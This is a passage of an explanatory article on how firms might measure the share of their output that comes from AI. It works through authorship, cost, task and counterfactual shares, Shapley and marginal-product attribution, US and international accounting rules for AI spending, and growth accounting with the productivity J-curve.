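# Can firms measure how much of their output comes from AI systems?

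## What does it mean to say that a share of output comes from AI?

The share of a firm's output that comes from AI is the part due to AI systems rather than to its staff, its equipment and the things it buys from other firms. Companies now publish such figures, such as the percentage of their software code that AI wrote, and investors, statisticians and governments want to know what they mean. A firm has to define the share before measuring it, because the phrase has several meanings and the same firm can truthfully give a different number under each.

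A hypothetical firm sells market reports and employs one analyst, who works with an AI system. The analyst alone would finish 60 reports a month. The AI alone, with nobody to direct or check it, would produce 20 that customers would accept. Together they produce 100. The firm could give any of four figures for the share of its output that comes from AI, each true in some sense: 90 percent (the share of reports the AI drafts), 5 percent (the AI's share of the firm's costs), 40 percent (the drop in output if the AI disappeared), or 20 percent (the share of current output the AI could produce alone).

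### Output, productivity and substitution

A firm's output can be measured in units, here 100 reports, or in money. Suppose each report sells for $200, so monthly revenue is $20,000. Monthly costs are $10,000: $8,000 for the analyst's pay, $1,500 for data and office services, and $500 for the AI. Value added is revenue minus the cost of goods and services bought from others. Here that cost is the $2,000 spent on data, office services and AI, so value added is $18,000. The UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024), a draft of the international standard for national accounts, treats value added as the balancing item of the production account, before or after deducting the wearing out of equipment and the depletion of natural resources. The $500 AI fee is revenue to the AI supplier and is not part of the report firm's value added. A firm that ran its own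 model on its own servers would have no such fee to deduct, and could show higher value added for the same 100 reports.

Labour productivity is output divided by labour input. If the analyst works 160 hours a month, labour productivity rises from 0.375 reports an hour without the AI to 0.625 with it. The OECD's *Measuring Productivity* (2001), a manual for statistical offices, warns that people easily misread this ratio as the productivity of individual workers, when it also depends on the other inputs they have. The analyst may be no more skilled or hard-working than before. The manual also explains that output per hour rises when a firm outsources work, because purchases replace labour. Value added per hour is less sensitive to outsourcing, because the purchases are subtracted from the numerator as the hours in the denominator fall. Bought-in AI affects both ratios in the same way as outsourcing.

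A production function is a formula that gives the most output a firm can get from each combination of inputs. For the report firm, four values are known: 0 with no inputs, 60 with the analyst alone, 20 with the AI alone and 100 with both.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a firm uses when their relative price changes by one percent. At zero, the firm needs the inputs in a fixed ratio, and more of one is useless without more of the other. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) assumes such a ratio between the labour of managing AI and the labour of doing the remaining tasks by hand. When the elasticity is high, the firm can easily use either input in place of the other. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models labour markets in developing economies, AI and labour are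 complements only when the elasticity is below one, and cheaper AI then makes firms want more of both. The true value for AI is uncertain. The paper cites an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States, but notes that this is for traditional capital, not AI.

### Four quantities that people confuse

The **authorship share** is the fraction of finished items that an AI system generated, here 90 percent. It is easy to count, but the result depends on the counting rule, since a report that the AI drafted and the analyst completely rewrote still counts as one of the 90. The share can also miss the AI's influence on the other ten reports, because the analyst may have typed every word of them after taking the topic and outline from the AI. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that an AI system may shape goals, constraints and intermediate judgments through its suggestions and clarifying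 questions, which makes the human and AI contributions hard to separate by looking only at the output.

The **AI cost share** is spending on AI as a fraction of all costs, here $500 out of $10,000, or 5 percent. It changes with the price of AI even when nothing else changes. If the supplier halved its fee, the share would fall to about 2.6 percent even if the firm still made the same reports in the same way.

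The **task share** is the fraction of tasks, or of working time, that AI handles. Suppose a report takes four steps: choosing the question, gathering figures, drafting, and checking. On the reports it drafts, the AI does the gathering and drafting, which is half of the steps. Those two steps used to take the analyst 120 of the 160 minutes per report, so the AI handles three quarters of the original work by time. But the analyst's average time per report has fallen by only 40 percent, to 96 minutes, because instructing the AI and correcting its drafts also take time.

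A large share of tasks does not imply a similar share of output. In a model of automation by the economists Jones and Tonetti, the elasticity of substitution among tasks is below one, which they call "weak links". The tasks performed by slowly improving human labour therefore still limit output, even after machines have taken over most of the others. Jones (2026) gives an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

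The **counterfactual contribution** is the output the firm would lose if the AI were removed and people adjusted as best they could. Here it is 40 reports. The figure depends on how long people have to adjust. On the first morning of an outage, the analyst might get almost nothing done. Over a year, the firm could hire a second analyst with the same skills, and the two would make 120 reports without any AI. No reports would be missing, and the AI's contribution would show up as the salary it had saved. The figure also depends on what "removing the AI" means. Cancelling one supplier's contract would reduce output little if a rival sells an equivalent system. A counterfactual figure is therefore incomplete unless it states the time horizon and the fallback.

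### Why the contributions add up to more than the output

The firm makes 100 reports with the analyst and the AI. It would lose 40 of them without the AI and 80 if the AI ran alone. These losses add up to 120, more than the firm's total output.

Working separately, the analyst would produce 60 reports and the AI 20, which explains 80 of the 100. The other 20 exist only because the two work together. Removing either one would lose all 20, so they are counted in both losses. The amount by which the two losses together exceed 100 always equals this joint part, which can be negative. If the AI alone could make 60 reports, each removal would lose 40, and the losses would sum to only 80.

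*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar distinction for decisions. It separates the value of an AI system's information by itself from the value it adds to what a particular person already knows. The added value is greater exactly when the AI's information and the person's are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In the reports example, the corresponding figures are 20 alone and 40 added. How much a person gains from a better AI depends on how much its information overlaps with what the person already knows, so an AI that scores higher when tested alone may add a great deal or very little.

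Economists recognised this double counting long before AI. In *Elasticity of supply as a determinant of distribution*, a chapter of the collection *Economic essays*, Douglas (1927) considered crediting each input with all the output that would be lost without it. There would be no output without labour and very little without capital, and Douglas estimated that the combined claims, including land's, would come to nearly four times the national product. John Stuart Mill had already gone further in *The Principles of Political Economy*. Writing about labour and nature, he argued that when two conditions are equally necessary, it is meaningless to say how much each produced, just as it is meaningless to ask which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting.

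Mill's objection applies fully only when both inputs are necessary. At the report firm, it applies to the 20 joint reports but not to the other 80, so the dispute over AI's share of the firm's output is only about those 20.

### The Shapley value

A well-known rule for dividing a joint product comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a participant's share as its expected marginal worth to a group that forms at random. This share is the amount by which output rises when the participant joins, averaged over every order in which the participants could arrive, of which there are only two when there are two participants.

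| Order of joining | Added by the AI | Added by the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then analyst | 20 | 80 |
| Analyst, then AI | 40 | 60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 70 |

The credits now sum to 100. Each side keeps what it could make alone and receives half of the joint 20.

The equal split follows from the postulates behind the rule. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies these three together: symmetry (participants in identical positions get identical credit), efficiency (the credits add up to the whole) and additivity (credit for two separate undertakings is the sum of the credits for each). These are reasonable requirements for a fair division, but the firm could prefer others. If it divided the joint 20 in proportion to what each side makes alone, the AI would get 25 reports instead of 30, and no experiment could show that 30 is correct and 25 mistaken.

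The result also depends on what counts as a participant. Suppose the firm subscribes to a second, identical AI system that adds nothing to the 100 reports because one is enough. With six possible orders of joining, each AI system is now credited with 13.3 reports and the analyst with 73.3. The total credit to AI falls from 30 to 26.7, although output has not changed. Removing just one of the AI systems would not reduce output.

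The Shapley value also depends on what "absent" means. If the analyst without the paid AI would use a free chatbot and make 80 reports, the paid system's Shapley value drops from 30 to 20. The same issue arises when researchers use Shapley values to explain a model's prediction by dividing it among the pieces of data that went into it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values in that field as a family of definitions, one for each way of modelling the absence of a piece of data, and notes that different choices can produce different attributions.

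The calculation also becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Twenty inputs form more than a million combinations, and a firm has tried only a handful of them. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which uses Shapley credit to train teams of AI agents, calls the exact calculation intractable and approximates it, even though software agents are far easier to rerun than a company.

### The marginal product and Euler's theorem

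Economists usually start from the marginal product of an input, which is the extra output from adding a small unit of it while everything else stays fixed. The standard illustration comes from Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, in which a farmer reckons that one more shepherd would add twenty sheep a year to the flock's output. The farmer gains by hiring the shepherd if the wage is below the price of twenty sheep, and is in doubt if the two are equal. A manager can likewise compare the value of the output that another block of AI use would add with the price of that block.

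Now suppose that production has constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output. A theorem of the mathematician Leonhard Euler then applies: multiply the quantity of each input by its marginal product, add up the results, and the sum is exactly total output. For an analyst's time *H* and AI use *A*,

output = *H* × (marginal product of *H*) + *A* × (marginal product of *A*).

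If each input is paid its marginal product, the payments add up to total output, with nothing left over or counted twice. Wicksteed argued for this result in 1894, and Flux's *Review of Philip H. Wicksteed's Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws* gave a short proof from Euler's theorem the same year. Lee (2010), in *The product exhaustion theorem*, credits Flux with making the connection to Euler's theorem. This method avoids double counting because it values every unit of an input at the rate of the last small unit, whereas the removal test takes away the whole input at once.

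Here is a formula that fits the report firm, with *H* and *A* scaled so that each equals 1 today:

reports = 60*H* + 20*A* + 20√(*H* × *A*).

The production function gives 60 reports for the analyst alone, 20 for the AI alone and 100 for both together, and it has constant returns to scale. One percent more AI use adds about 0.3 reports, and one percent more of the analyst's time adds about 0.7. At those rates, the AI is credited with 30 reports and the analyst with 70, the same as their Shapley values.

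The agreement depends on the square root. With 20 × *H*^0.75 × *A*^0.25 in place of that term, the formula still gives 60, 20 and 100, but the marginal products divide the output into 25 for the AI and 75 for the analyst. To calculate the economist's division, the firm would therefore have to know how output responds to small changes in AI use, as well as what each side makes alone and together. Shapley's paper also shows that if every minute of work and every AI session counts as a separate tiny participant, the Shapley value becomes an average of marginal products as all inputs grow in proportion from zero to their present level. Under constant returns, those marginal products stay the same along the way, so the two divisions coincide.

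In competitive markets, the firm would not need to estimate a formula. A firm that takes prices as given buys AI until the last dollar spent on it brings in one dollar of revenue, so the price of each input can be used to infer its marginal product, and cost shares equal output shares. Growth accounting, which statisticians use to divide output growth among inputs, relies on this step. According to the OECD manual, it requires constant returns to scale, firms that minimise costs, competitive markets, and inputs that firms can adjust without extra cost.

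The report firm does not meet these conditions. Under the square-root formula, the AI's 30 reports are worth $6,000, but the AI bill is $500. There are good reasons to expect similar gaps with real AI systems.

Constant returns are doubtful, especially for AI developers. Romer showed in *Endogenous Technological Change* that price-taking competition cannot survive when production uses a nonrival input, meaning one that any number of people can use at the same time. A trained AI model is close to nonrival because its developer pays for the training once and can then run copies for any number of customers, although each copy needs computing power. Doubling the staff and computers would double the service, and improving the model as well would more than double it. Marginal products then add up to more than the output, so no firm can pay them all in full. A developer that charged only the cost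 of answering one more query would not recover the cost of training. For a customer that buys AI by the query, constant returns may still be a tolerable approximation.

Prices are a further problem. A supplier with few rivals can charge more than the competitive price, and one trying to win customers can charge below cost. Under a flat monthly subscription, an extra query costs the user nothing, however much it is worth. Firms also need time to reorganise work around a new tool, so for a while they may use much less of it than would be profitable. According to Flux, Wicksteed had already conceded that the constant-returns assumption is not correct for monopolies generally.

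Even in a perfectly competitive market, the theorem would be about what inputs earn. John Bates Clark claimed in 1899 that frictionless competition would give every agent of production "the amount of wealth which that agent creates". HET Website's *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution* pairs this claim with a 1955 reply by the economist Fritz Machlup, who asked readers to "forget or disregard" what Clark had written about it.

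### Which quantity suits which decision

For **pricing**, the relevant quantity is the counterfactual contribution in money. The report firm should pay at most $8,000 a month for its AI, the price of 40 reports, and less if a cheaper system could replace it. The AI cost share has the narrower use of showing how much a change in the supplier's price would affect the firm. Doubling the fee, for example, would raise total costs by 5 percent. A Shapley value is suited to dividing money between partners who have agreed on the rule beforehand.

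**Staffing** decisions require the marginal product of labour with the AI already in place. Under the square-root formula, a second analyst would add about 68 reports a month. If customers would buy them, those reports would be worth about $13,700, compared with a salary of $8,000. The task share helps a manager redesign the analyst's job because it shows which steps have moved from the analyst to the AI. A manager who dismissed the analyst because of the 90 percent authorship share would reduce output from 100 reports to 20.

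The decision to invest in more AI should likewise depend on what the next unit would add, not on the average. The present system adds 40 reports for $500. By the same formula, a second $500 would add about 28. That is still an excellent return, but extrapolating from the first $500 would overstate the gain by more than 40 percent.

The authorship share is useful for assessing **risk** from systematic faults. If the AI consistently misreads one common type of table, up to 90 of the month's 100 reports may contain the same error, even if the AI costs little and the firm could easily replace it. To assess the risk from an outage, the firm instead needs the counterfactual contribution over the first hours or days, before anyone has had time to adjust.

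## What can a firm's accounts show about its use of AI?

A firm's financial accounts record what it bought, sold, owned and owed, but almost nothing about how it made its products. The report firm's revenue is $20,000 a month whether the AI drafted 90 of the 100 reports or none of them, so nobody could work out the authorship share or the counterfactual contribution from revenue. The accounts do include the $500 the firm paid for AI.

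A firm's revenue figures can show AI only when AI is the product, such as a developer's subscriptions to its models. Under US rules, a software company that adds AI features to its product must decide whether they are a separate promise to the customer. *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm Crowe, explains that AI embedded throughout a platform is typically not separate, while an add-on module that customers can activate independently is more likely to be. Two companies could therefore package the same feature differently, and only one of them would assign any revenue to it.

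### Where AI spending appears

US accounting has no standard specific to AI, so firms apply older rules for software, research and equipment. These rules mostly determine when a cost reduces profit. A firm *expenses* a cost by deducting all of it from profit in the current period. It *capitalises* a cost by recording an asset and deducting the cost gradually over the asset's life, as depreciation for equipment or amortisation for software.

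| Spending | Usual treatment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions and fees for a hosted model | Expense | Operating costs, or cost of revenue if the model runs inside a product the firm sells |
| The firm's own servers and chips | Asset | Depreciation, along with other equipment |
| Staff time spent redesigning work | Expense | Wages |
| Research | Expense | Research and development |
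| Software built for the firm's own use | Expense at first, then asset | Wages and fees at first, then amortisation |

Under US accounting rules, a hosted AI system counts as a software licence only if the customer has the right to take a copy without significant penalty and could feasibly run it. According to Crowe, most enterprise AI contracts do not qualify, so the subscription is an expense. International rules lead to the same result. The committee that interprets the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004) decided in 2019 that access to software on a supplier's cloud is a service, because the supplier chooses when to update the software and what hardware to run it on.

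Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* advises firms to classify AI expenses by the activity they support, such as research, customer service or administration. The fee for a single contract with an AI supplier may therefore be spread over several lines, none of which has "AI" in its name.

Firms also expense most of what they spend on adapting to AI. The international standard requires them to expense training and reorganisation costs, even though they expect future benefits. A firm does not control the benefits of training, for example, because trained employees can leave. Brookings' *Counting AI* lists prompt libraries, internal evaluation systems and curated data as other useful things that firms build and mostly expense. Firms that have invested heavily in using AI well may therefore show little of that investment on their balance sheets.

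### Research and software development

Both sets of rules require firms to expense research. Development turns research findings into a usable design. The international standard requires a firm to capitalise development costs once it can show that the project is technically feasible, that the result will probably bring in benefits, and that the firm intends to finish the project, has the resources to do so, can use or sell the result, and can measure the costs reliably. If the firm cannot separate research from development, it expenses both.

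In the standard's example, a firm spends 1,000 currency units in a year on a new production process, but it meets the tests only in the last month, after spending 900. It records an asset of 100, although the know-how is worth an estimated 500. The firm can never add the 900 to the asset, so the balance sheet shows neither the full cost of the process nor its value.

US rules for software that a firm builds for its own use are about to change. At present, the firm expenses the preliminary stage, capitalises application development and expenses the training and maintenance that follow. FASB's *Accounting Standards Update 2025-06* (2025), from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, removes these stages because many software teams now work in short repeated cycles. Instead, a firm must start capitalising when two conditions hold:

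- Management has authorised the project and committed to funding it.
- The firm will probably complete the project and use the software as intended.

The second condition is not met while there is significant uncertainty about development. Such uncertainty exists if the software has novel or unproven functions that the firm has not yet resolved through coding and testing, or if the firm has not settled the software's main requirements. A firm is therefore likely to record spending on an experimental AI tool as an expense for longer than spending on a routine payroll program.

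The update becomes mandatory for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2027, but firms may adopt it early, so for now two similar firms may be following different rules. FASB expects little change for most software, but it expects firms to capitalise less of the cost of software they provide to customers through the cloud. In *FASB modernizes guidance on accounting for internal-use software* (2025), EY expects that firms may need to use more judgement than they do now.

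AI coding agents complicate the accounts further, because one session may include both new development, which the firm can capitalise, and repairs to an old system, which it cannot. Deloitte compares two firms that each pay $1 million in advance. The first buys a million AI credits and expects to use them all. In one month it uses 200,000 on a new software project, 100,000 on maintenance and 50,000 on general research, so it capitalises $200,000 and expenses $150,000. The second buys the right to use up to 5 billion tokens (the small units of text or other data that suppliers count to measure AI use) but expects to use only about 600 million. It would pay $1 million whether it used 400 million or 900 million, so the payment is effectively a fixed fee for access. The firm may not divide that fee among projects in order to capitalise it, even if it records which project used each token.

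### Would the new breakdown of expenses help?

US companies will soon have to publish more detail about their costs. Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* explains the new standard, which applies to public companies and a few others. A company must state in a note how much of each relevant line of the income statement consists of inventory purchases, employee compensation, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets, and depletion of natural resources.

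The standard applies to annual periods beginning after 15 December 2026 and to interim periods in fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2027. Accounting Today's *FASB clarifies date of disaggregation standard* reports that FASB clarified the interim date for companies whose financial year does not match the calendar year. A calendar-year company will publish its first annual breakdown, for 2027, in early 2028 unless it adopts the standard early.

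The breakdown will show what a company spends on labour but not what it spends on AI. Suppose a company reports research and development expense of $100 million in each of two successive years. In the first year, $70 million is employee compensation, $10 million is depreciation and $20 million is "other items". In the second, compensation falls to $60 million and other items rise to $30 million. An outsider can see that other spending replaced $10 million of labour costs, but not whether that spending was on AI.

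The spending might be on model fees, but it might equally be on consultants, contractors or ordinary cloud services. AI fees are not one of the required categories, so they normally fall into "other items", for which the company must give a total and a description in words but no separate amounts. It may publish its AI fees voluntarily. The standard can require a separate figure for the amortised cost of setting up a cloud service, if all of it falls within one line, but not for the subscription to that service.

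The labour figure also has limits. It covers only people who meet the legal definition of an employee, so a company that replaced 100 contractors with AI would report the same compensation as before. It also leaves out pay capitalised as software, which appears in later years as amortisation. It includes bonuses and share awards, so it can rise while working hours fall. Companies may use reasonable estimates for all of these amounts.

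The new note will be more useful for checking claims about AI than for measuring its use. Suppose a company announces that AI has cut the cost of its support staff by a third. If support staff account for much of the compensation in the relevant expense line, that compensation should fall. A fall would not prove the claim, since outsourcing has the same effect, but if compensation did not fall, there would be reason to question the claim.

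### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has revenue of $50 million and wages of $20 million. Its only other costs are $25 million of purchases from other firms. At the start of year 1, it signs a contract for AI models at $1 million a year. Crowe reports that large platform agreements commonly cost at least that much. The firm also spends $2 million on overtime and temporary staff while it retrains people and redesigns its procedures. From year 2, it needs $3 million less labour a year to produce the same output.

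| $ million | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wages | 20 | 22 | 17 | 17 |
| Other costs, including AI | 25 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Operating profit | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

In year 1, an outsider sees wages and purchases rise and profit fall by more than half. The table doesn't show that the $2 million was an investment in a new way of working. The gain comes later, and economists call this delay the productivity J-curve. After two years the firm has earned $9 million, compared with the $10 million it would have earned if it had done nothing, and it comes out ahead only in year 3.

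The pattern would look different if the firm had capitalised some of the cost. If $1.5 million of the $2 million had gone on employees' pay for writing code to connect the AI platform to the firm's own systems, US rules would allow the firm to spread that amount over the contract, say at $500,000 a year for three years. Profit would then be $3 million in year 1 and $6.5 million in each of the next two years, even though the firm would have done the same work and spent the same cash.

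Some of the effects do not appear in the accounts. If the staff had redesigned their work during normal hours, wages would have stayed at $20 million in year 1, but the firm would have lost whatever work they would otherwise have done in that time. If the firm passed the $3 million saving on to its customers, revenue would fall to $47 million and profit to $4 million. The accounts would then show a smaller, less profitable business, although it produced as much as before with less labour.

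A firm's accounts may also not show what it saved by using AI. Suppose demand grew, and without AI the firm would have had to raise its wage bill from $20 million to $23 million. With AI, it serves the extra customers and keeps wages at $20 million. It has saved $3 million, but the accounts include only the actual wages, and no rule requires a firm to report the people it did not hire. Redundancies are easier to detect because US companies must disclose material one-time termination payments.

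### How useful is the AI cost share?

The AI cost share is the easiest measure to audit. An auditor can check it against contracts, invoices and bank payments, and the supplier has its own records of the same sales. A figure for the whole firm also doesn't require linking each charge to a project, which is difficult. Deloitte points out that suppliers' usage reports may not identify the project or activity, and that a single request may pass through several models or suppliers.

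The firm must still define what it is counting. A practical measure would add the fees for AI services used during the year, whether expensed or capitalised, to the depreciation and running costs of equipment used only for AI, and divide the sum by the cost of everything the firm used that year. In the worked example, this share is 2.1 percent in year 1. Counting the reorganisation as well would raise it to 6.3 percent, but an auditor would then have to judge which overtime hours were due to AI.

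Most firms spend a small share of their revenue on AI. In a survey by BCG (2026), technology companies planned to spend 2.1 percent of revenue on AI in 2026, financial institutions 2.0 percent, and industrial and real estate companies 0.8 percent. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that US firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Spending varies widely around these averages. According to the *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), which uses data from the payments company Ramp, the median firm using AI spends $11.95 per employee per month on it, while the top 1 percent spend more than $7,400. In Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), an Nvidia vice president said his team spends far more on computing than on its employees.

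Falling prices make a firm's AI cost share hard to compare over time. IDC (2026), a market research firm, cites data showing that the average price of tokens fell by about half in a year, but firms' bills did not fall as much because they used more tokens. If the price halves and a firm doubles its use, its AI cost share stays the same. Better models cause the same problem, since a firm may get twice as much useful work for the same fee. If firms published the number of tokens they used as well as the amount they spent, readers could tell changes in price from changes in volume, but they still could not see changes in quality.

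**Waste** raises the share without raising output. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Both companies have since dropped their leaderboards. Uber's technology chief said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget by mid-April, and Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month. According to leaked audio from the consulting firm Accenture, described in *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026), a major use of tokens was converting PDFs into presentation slides. An auditor could verify all of this spending and still not know whether it was worthwhile.

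A firm's accounts can understate its use of AI because they often miss AI embedded in other products. Brookings notes that software suppliers often add AI features to existing products without changing the price. The customer's invoice then shows no AI. Some suppliers have begun to charge separately. In Ramp's data, usage-based billing accounts for 36 percent of spending on embedded AI, up from 24 percent a year earlier. A firm's other suppliers may also use AI. If its lawyers draft contracts with AI, for example, the accounts show only a legal expense.

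A firm that wants a complete figure could ask its main suppliers to estimate the AI portion of each bill, but those estimates would be much harder to audit than the firm's own invoices. A reasonable compromise is to publish the amount spent on AI bought directly and list the major products with embedded AI separately, without prices.

The most basic limitation of a firm's accounts is that they record what AI costs, not how much it contributes to output. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026) cites data from Jellyfish, a platform that tracks software teams, in which the developers who used AI most were twice as productive at ten times the cost. Even the doubling may not be due to AI, since more productive developers may use it more. In the worked example, the AI saves $3 million a year and accounts for 2.3 percent of costs in year 2. If it had saved nothing and wages had returned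 to $20 million, its share would have been 2.2 percent.

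## Can productivity statistics separate AI's contribution from everything else?

Growth accounting is the standard method for dividing output growth among its causes. Statistical offices apply it to industries and whole economies, and a firm could apply it to its own figures. The method can include AI as an input, but it values AI's contribution at roughly what firms pay for it. Any further benefit goes into a residual, along with the effects of everything else nobody measured.

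### Growth accounting with AI as an input

The calculation starts with the growth of output and of each input, after removing changes in price. The statistician multiplies each input's growth by its income share, meaning its share of all payments to inputs. These products add up to the growth that the inputs explain. The rest is the residual, which economists call total factor productivity:

output growth = (labour share × labour growth) + (capital share × capital growth) + (AI share × AI growth) + residual.

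Economists usually measure growth as a change in natural logarithms, so a doubling counts as log 2, or 69.3 percent. In the example below, a firm's output in units grows by 5 percent. The firm doubles its use of AI in a year when the price of AI halves, so AI's share stays at 2 percent.

| Input | Income share | Growth (%) | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 60% | 1.0 | 0.60 |
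| Equipment and other purchases | 38% | 2.0 | 0.76 |
| AI services | 2% | 69.3 | 1.39 |
| Residual | | | 2.25 |
| Output | | 5.0 | 5.00 |

The method attributes about 1.4 points of growth to AI, whatever the AI did. If the AI had been useless and output had grown by only 3 percent, the measured contribution would still be 1.4 points and the residual would fall to 0.25. If the AI had caused all of the growth above what labour and equipment explain, its true contribution would be 3.6 points, but the method would leave 2.25 of them in the residual.

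This happens because growth accounting uses the income share in place of the marginal product. The error can be large, as it is for the report firm, whose AI is worth far more than it costs. Doubling the firm's AI use would raise output from 100 reports to about 128, an increase of 25 log points. AI's cost share would rise from 5 to 9.5 percent. Using the average of those two shares, growth accounting would attribute 5 of the 25 points to AI and the other 20 to the residual.

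A firm cannot recover those 20 points from the residual, because the residual also contains better management, economies of scale, fuller use of equipment in a busy year, and errors in the data. In the table, if labour had really grown by 2 percent instead of 1, the residual would be 0.6 points too high, an error nearly half the size of AI's contribution.

### Measuring AI in the national accounts

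The national accounts have no separate line for AI. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft from April, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) treat AI as a form of capital that combines software, data and computing equipment. They propose tracking the share of income that goes to AI capital and the rate at which AI's rental price changes.

The rental price is the cost of using one unit of AI for one period. A firm that rents AI pays this price directly. A firm that owns the equipment can calculate it by multiplying the purchase price by the sum of the required return, the rate of wear and the rate at which the price of equivalent equipment is falling. For example, a $1,000 chip with an annual required return of 5 percent, wear of 20 percent and a price decline of 25 percent costs $500 a year to use. The draft's formula subtracts the price decline, but its definitions imply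 adding it. If these rates stay constant, the rental price falls as fast as the purchase price, so the price of hosted AI is a reasonable guide to both.

AI's income share is hard to interpret without the price, because the effect of cheaper AI depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. Suppose the rental price of AI halves while wages stay the same. With an elasticity of 2, firms use four times as much AI per hour of labour, and their spending on AI doubles relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only 41 percent more and relative spending falls by 29 percent, so AI's share can fall even as its use grows.

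Bontadini and colleagues' estimates suggest that this may happen. Using data from nine industries in 12 countries between 1998 and 2019, they put the elasticity of substitution between software and all other inputs at 0.39. When they simulated a 10 percent annual fall in the price of computing equipment, communications equipment and software, the share of costs going to these inputs reached zero within 30 years, while labour's share rose. The data predate the spread of generative AI, and the researchers warn that AI could change how firms combine tasks, which might raise the elasticity above one.

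They identify three sources of error in the two measures.

**Cloud delivery** makes AI capital appear in the wrong industry. When a firm pays for a hosted model, the national accounts normally treat the fee as intermediate consumption, like electricity, although it resembles rent for equipment and software. If users pay $10 billion in such fees, the accounts record that $10 billion of capital income in the industry that supplies AI instead of the industries that use it. The total is about right, but the accounts understate how widely AI has spread.

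The 2025 revision of the international standard for national accounts corrects only part of this. It counts a long-term contract for dedicated cloud hardware as the user's investment if the user bears the operating risk, and a software licence of a year or more as the user's asset even if the software runs in the cloud. Neither rule covers paying per use, which is how firms buy most AI. When Bontadini and colleagues added cloud payments back to US industries outside software, the share of income going to digital capital rose noticeably, but they could not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing.

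The authors expect the misclassification to make total factor productivity look too low in AI-using industries while cloud spending is growing quickly. This applies to calculations based on value added. The table above uses gross output and counts AI as an input whether the firm rents or owns it, so reclassifying the fee would not change the residual.

**Quality change** causes errors in measured prices. Statisticians estimate the growth in AI use by dividing the growth of spending by the growth of prices, so a price index that misses improvements in the models understates the growth in use. Bontadini and colleagues collected launch prices for 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026. The price per token fell on trend by 24.5 percent a year, or by 38.5 percent after they adjusted for the models' capabilities. In growth accounting, if a firm doubled its spending on AI in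 a year and AI's average share was 2 percent, AI's estimated contribution to output growth would be 1.9 percentage points with the unadjusted index and 2.4 with the adjusted one.

The estimated fall in the adjusted price is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 14 to 56 percent a year. The adjustment divides each price by the model's score on an index of many benchmarks from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index has an arbitrary zero point, so a model scoring 150 does not necessarily do 15 percent more useful work than one scoring 130. Adding 100 points to every score would leave the gaps between models the same but make the adjusted price fall more slowly.

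A few developers account for most investment in frontier models, so industry and national totals largely reflect those companies. In the US data, most of the rise in digital capital's income share since 2017 was in the industries that produce software, and the increase elsewhere was modest.

Correcting all three errors would show more accurately how cheap AI is and how widely firms use it, but not how much output it adds. That also depends on whether firms use AI for the weak links in production, as the paper notes.

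### The productivity J-curve

Growth accounting also gets the timing of gains wrong. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) examines general-purpose technologies, such as computers, which firms can use well only after developing new processes, products and skills. As with the firm that spent $2 million on retraining and redesign, most of this investment does not appear as an asset. In national statistics, the omission makes productivity growth look too low at first and too high later.

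In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers produce 100 units of output a year. For one year, five of them stop their usual work to redesign procedures around AI. Measured output falls to 95 because the statistics do not count the new procedures as output, and productivity seems to drop by 5 percent. The next year, all 100 return to their usual work and produce 103 units using the new procedures. Measured productivity rises by more than 8 percent. Growth accounting attributes the whole rise to the residual because the investment behind it was never recorded.

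Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for earlier technologies. After adjusting for intangible investment related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures. In the 2018 working paper, they described the effects of AI at that time as "small but growing" and gave a figure of 11.3 percent for the end of 2004.

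Later research on AI found that some of the early losses are real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. It found that firms that adopted AI for industrial uses first lost productivity and gained only in the medium term. It attributes the losses to costly adjustment as well as mismeasurement, because unfinished goods piled up and firms bought robots and shed workers. Better statistics on intangible investment would therefore not remove the whole dip. The later gains also call for some caution because they depend on a firm getting through the initial losses. According to MIT Sloan, the losses were larger at older, more established companies. The data end before the spread of generative AI, which firms can adopt without rebuilding a production line.

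Economists disagree about whether the US economy has passed the bottom of the curve. Brynjolfsson argues that the AI take-off is now visible in US data, but the economist Torsten Slok wrote that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, February 2026). In July, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis still saw no measurable effect on aggregate productivity (Lichtenberg 2026, *Fed study*). The Kansas City Fed found that a few industries accounted for most of the recent pickup in productivity.

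The J-curve cannot settle this dispute. It predicts that measured productivity will be weak at first and strong later, but not when it will improve. Weak figures now could mean that firms are making investments the statistics miss, or that AI is not yet contributing much.

### Why comparing firms can mislead

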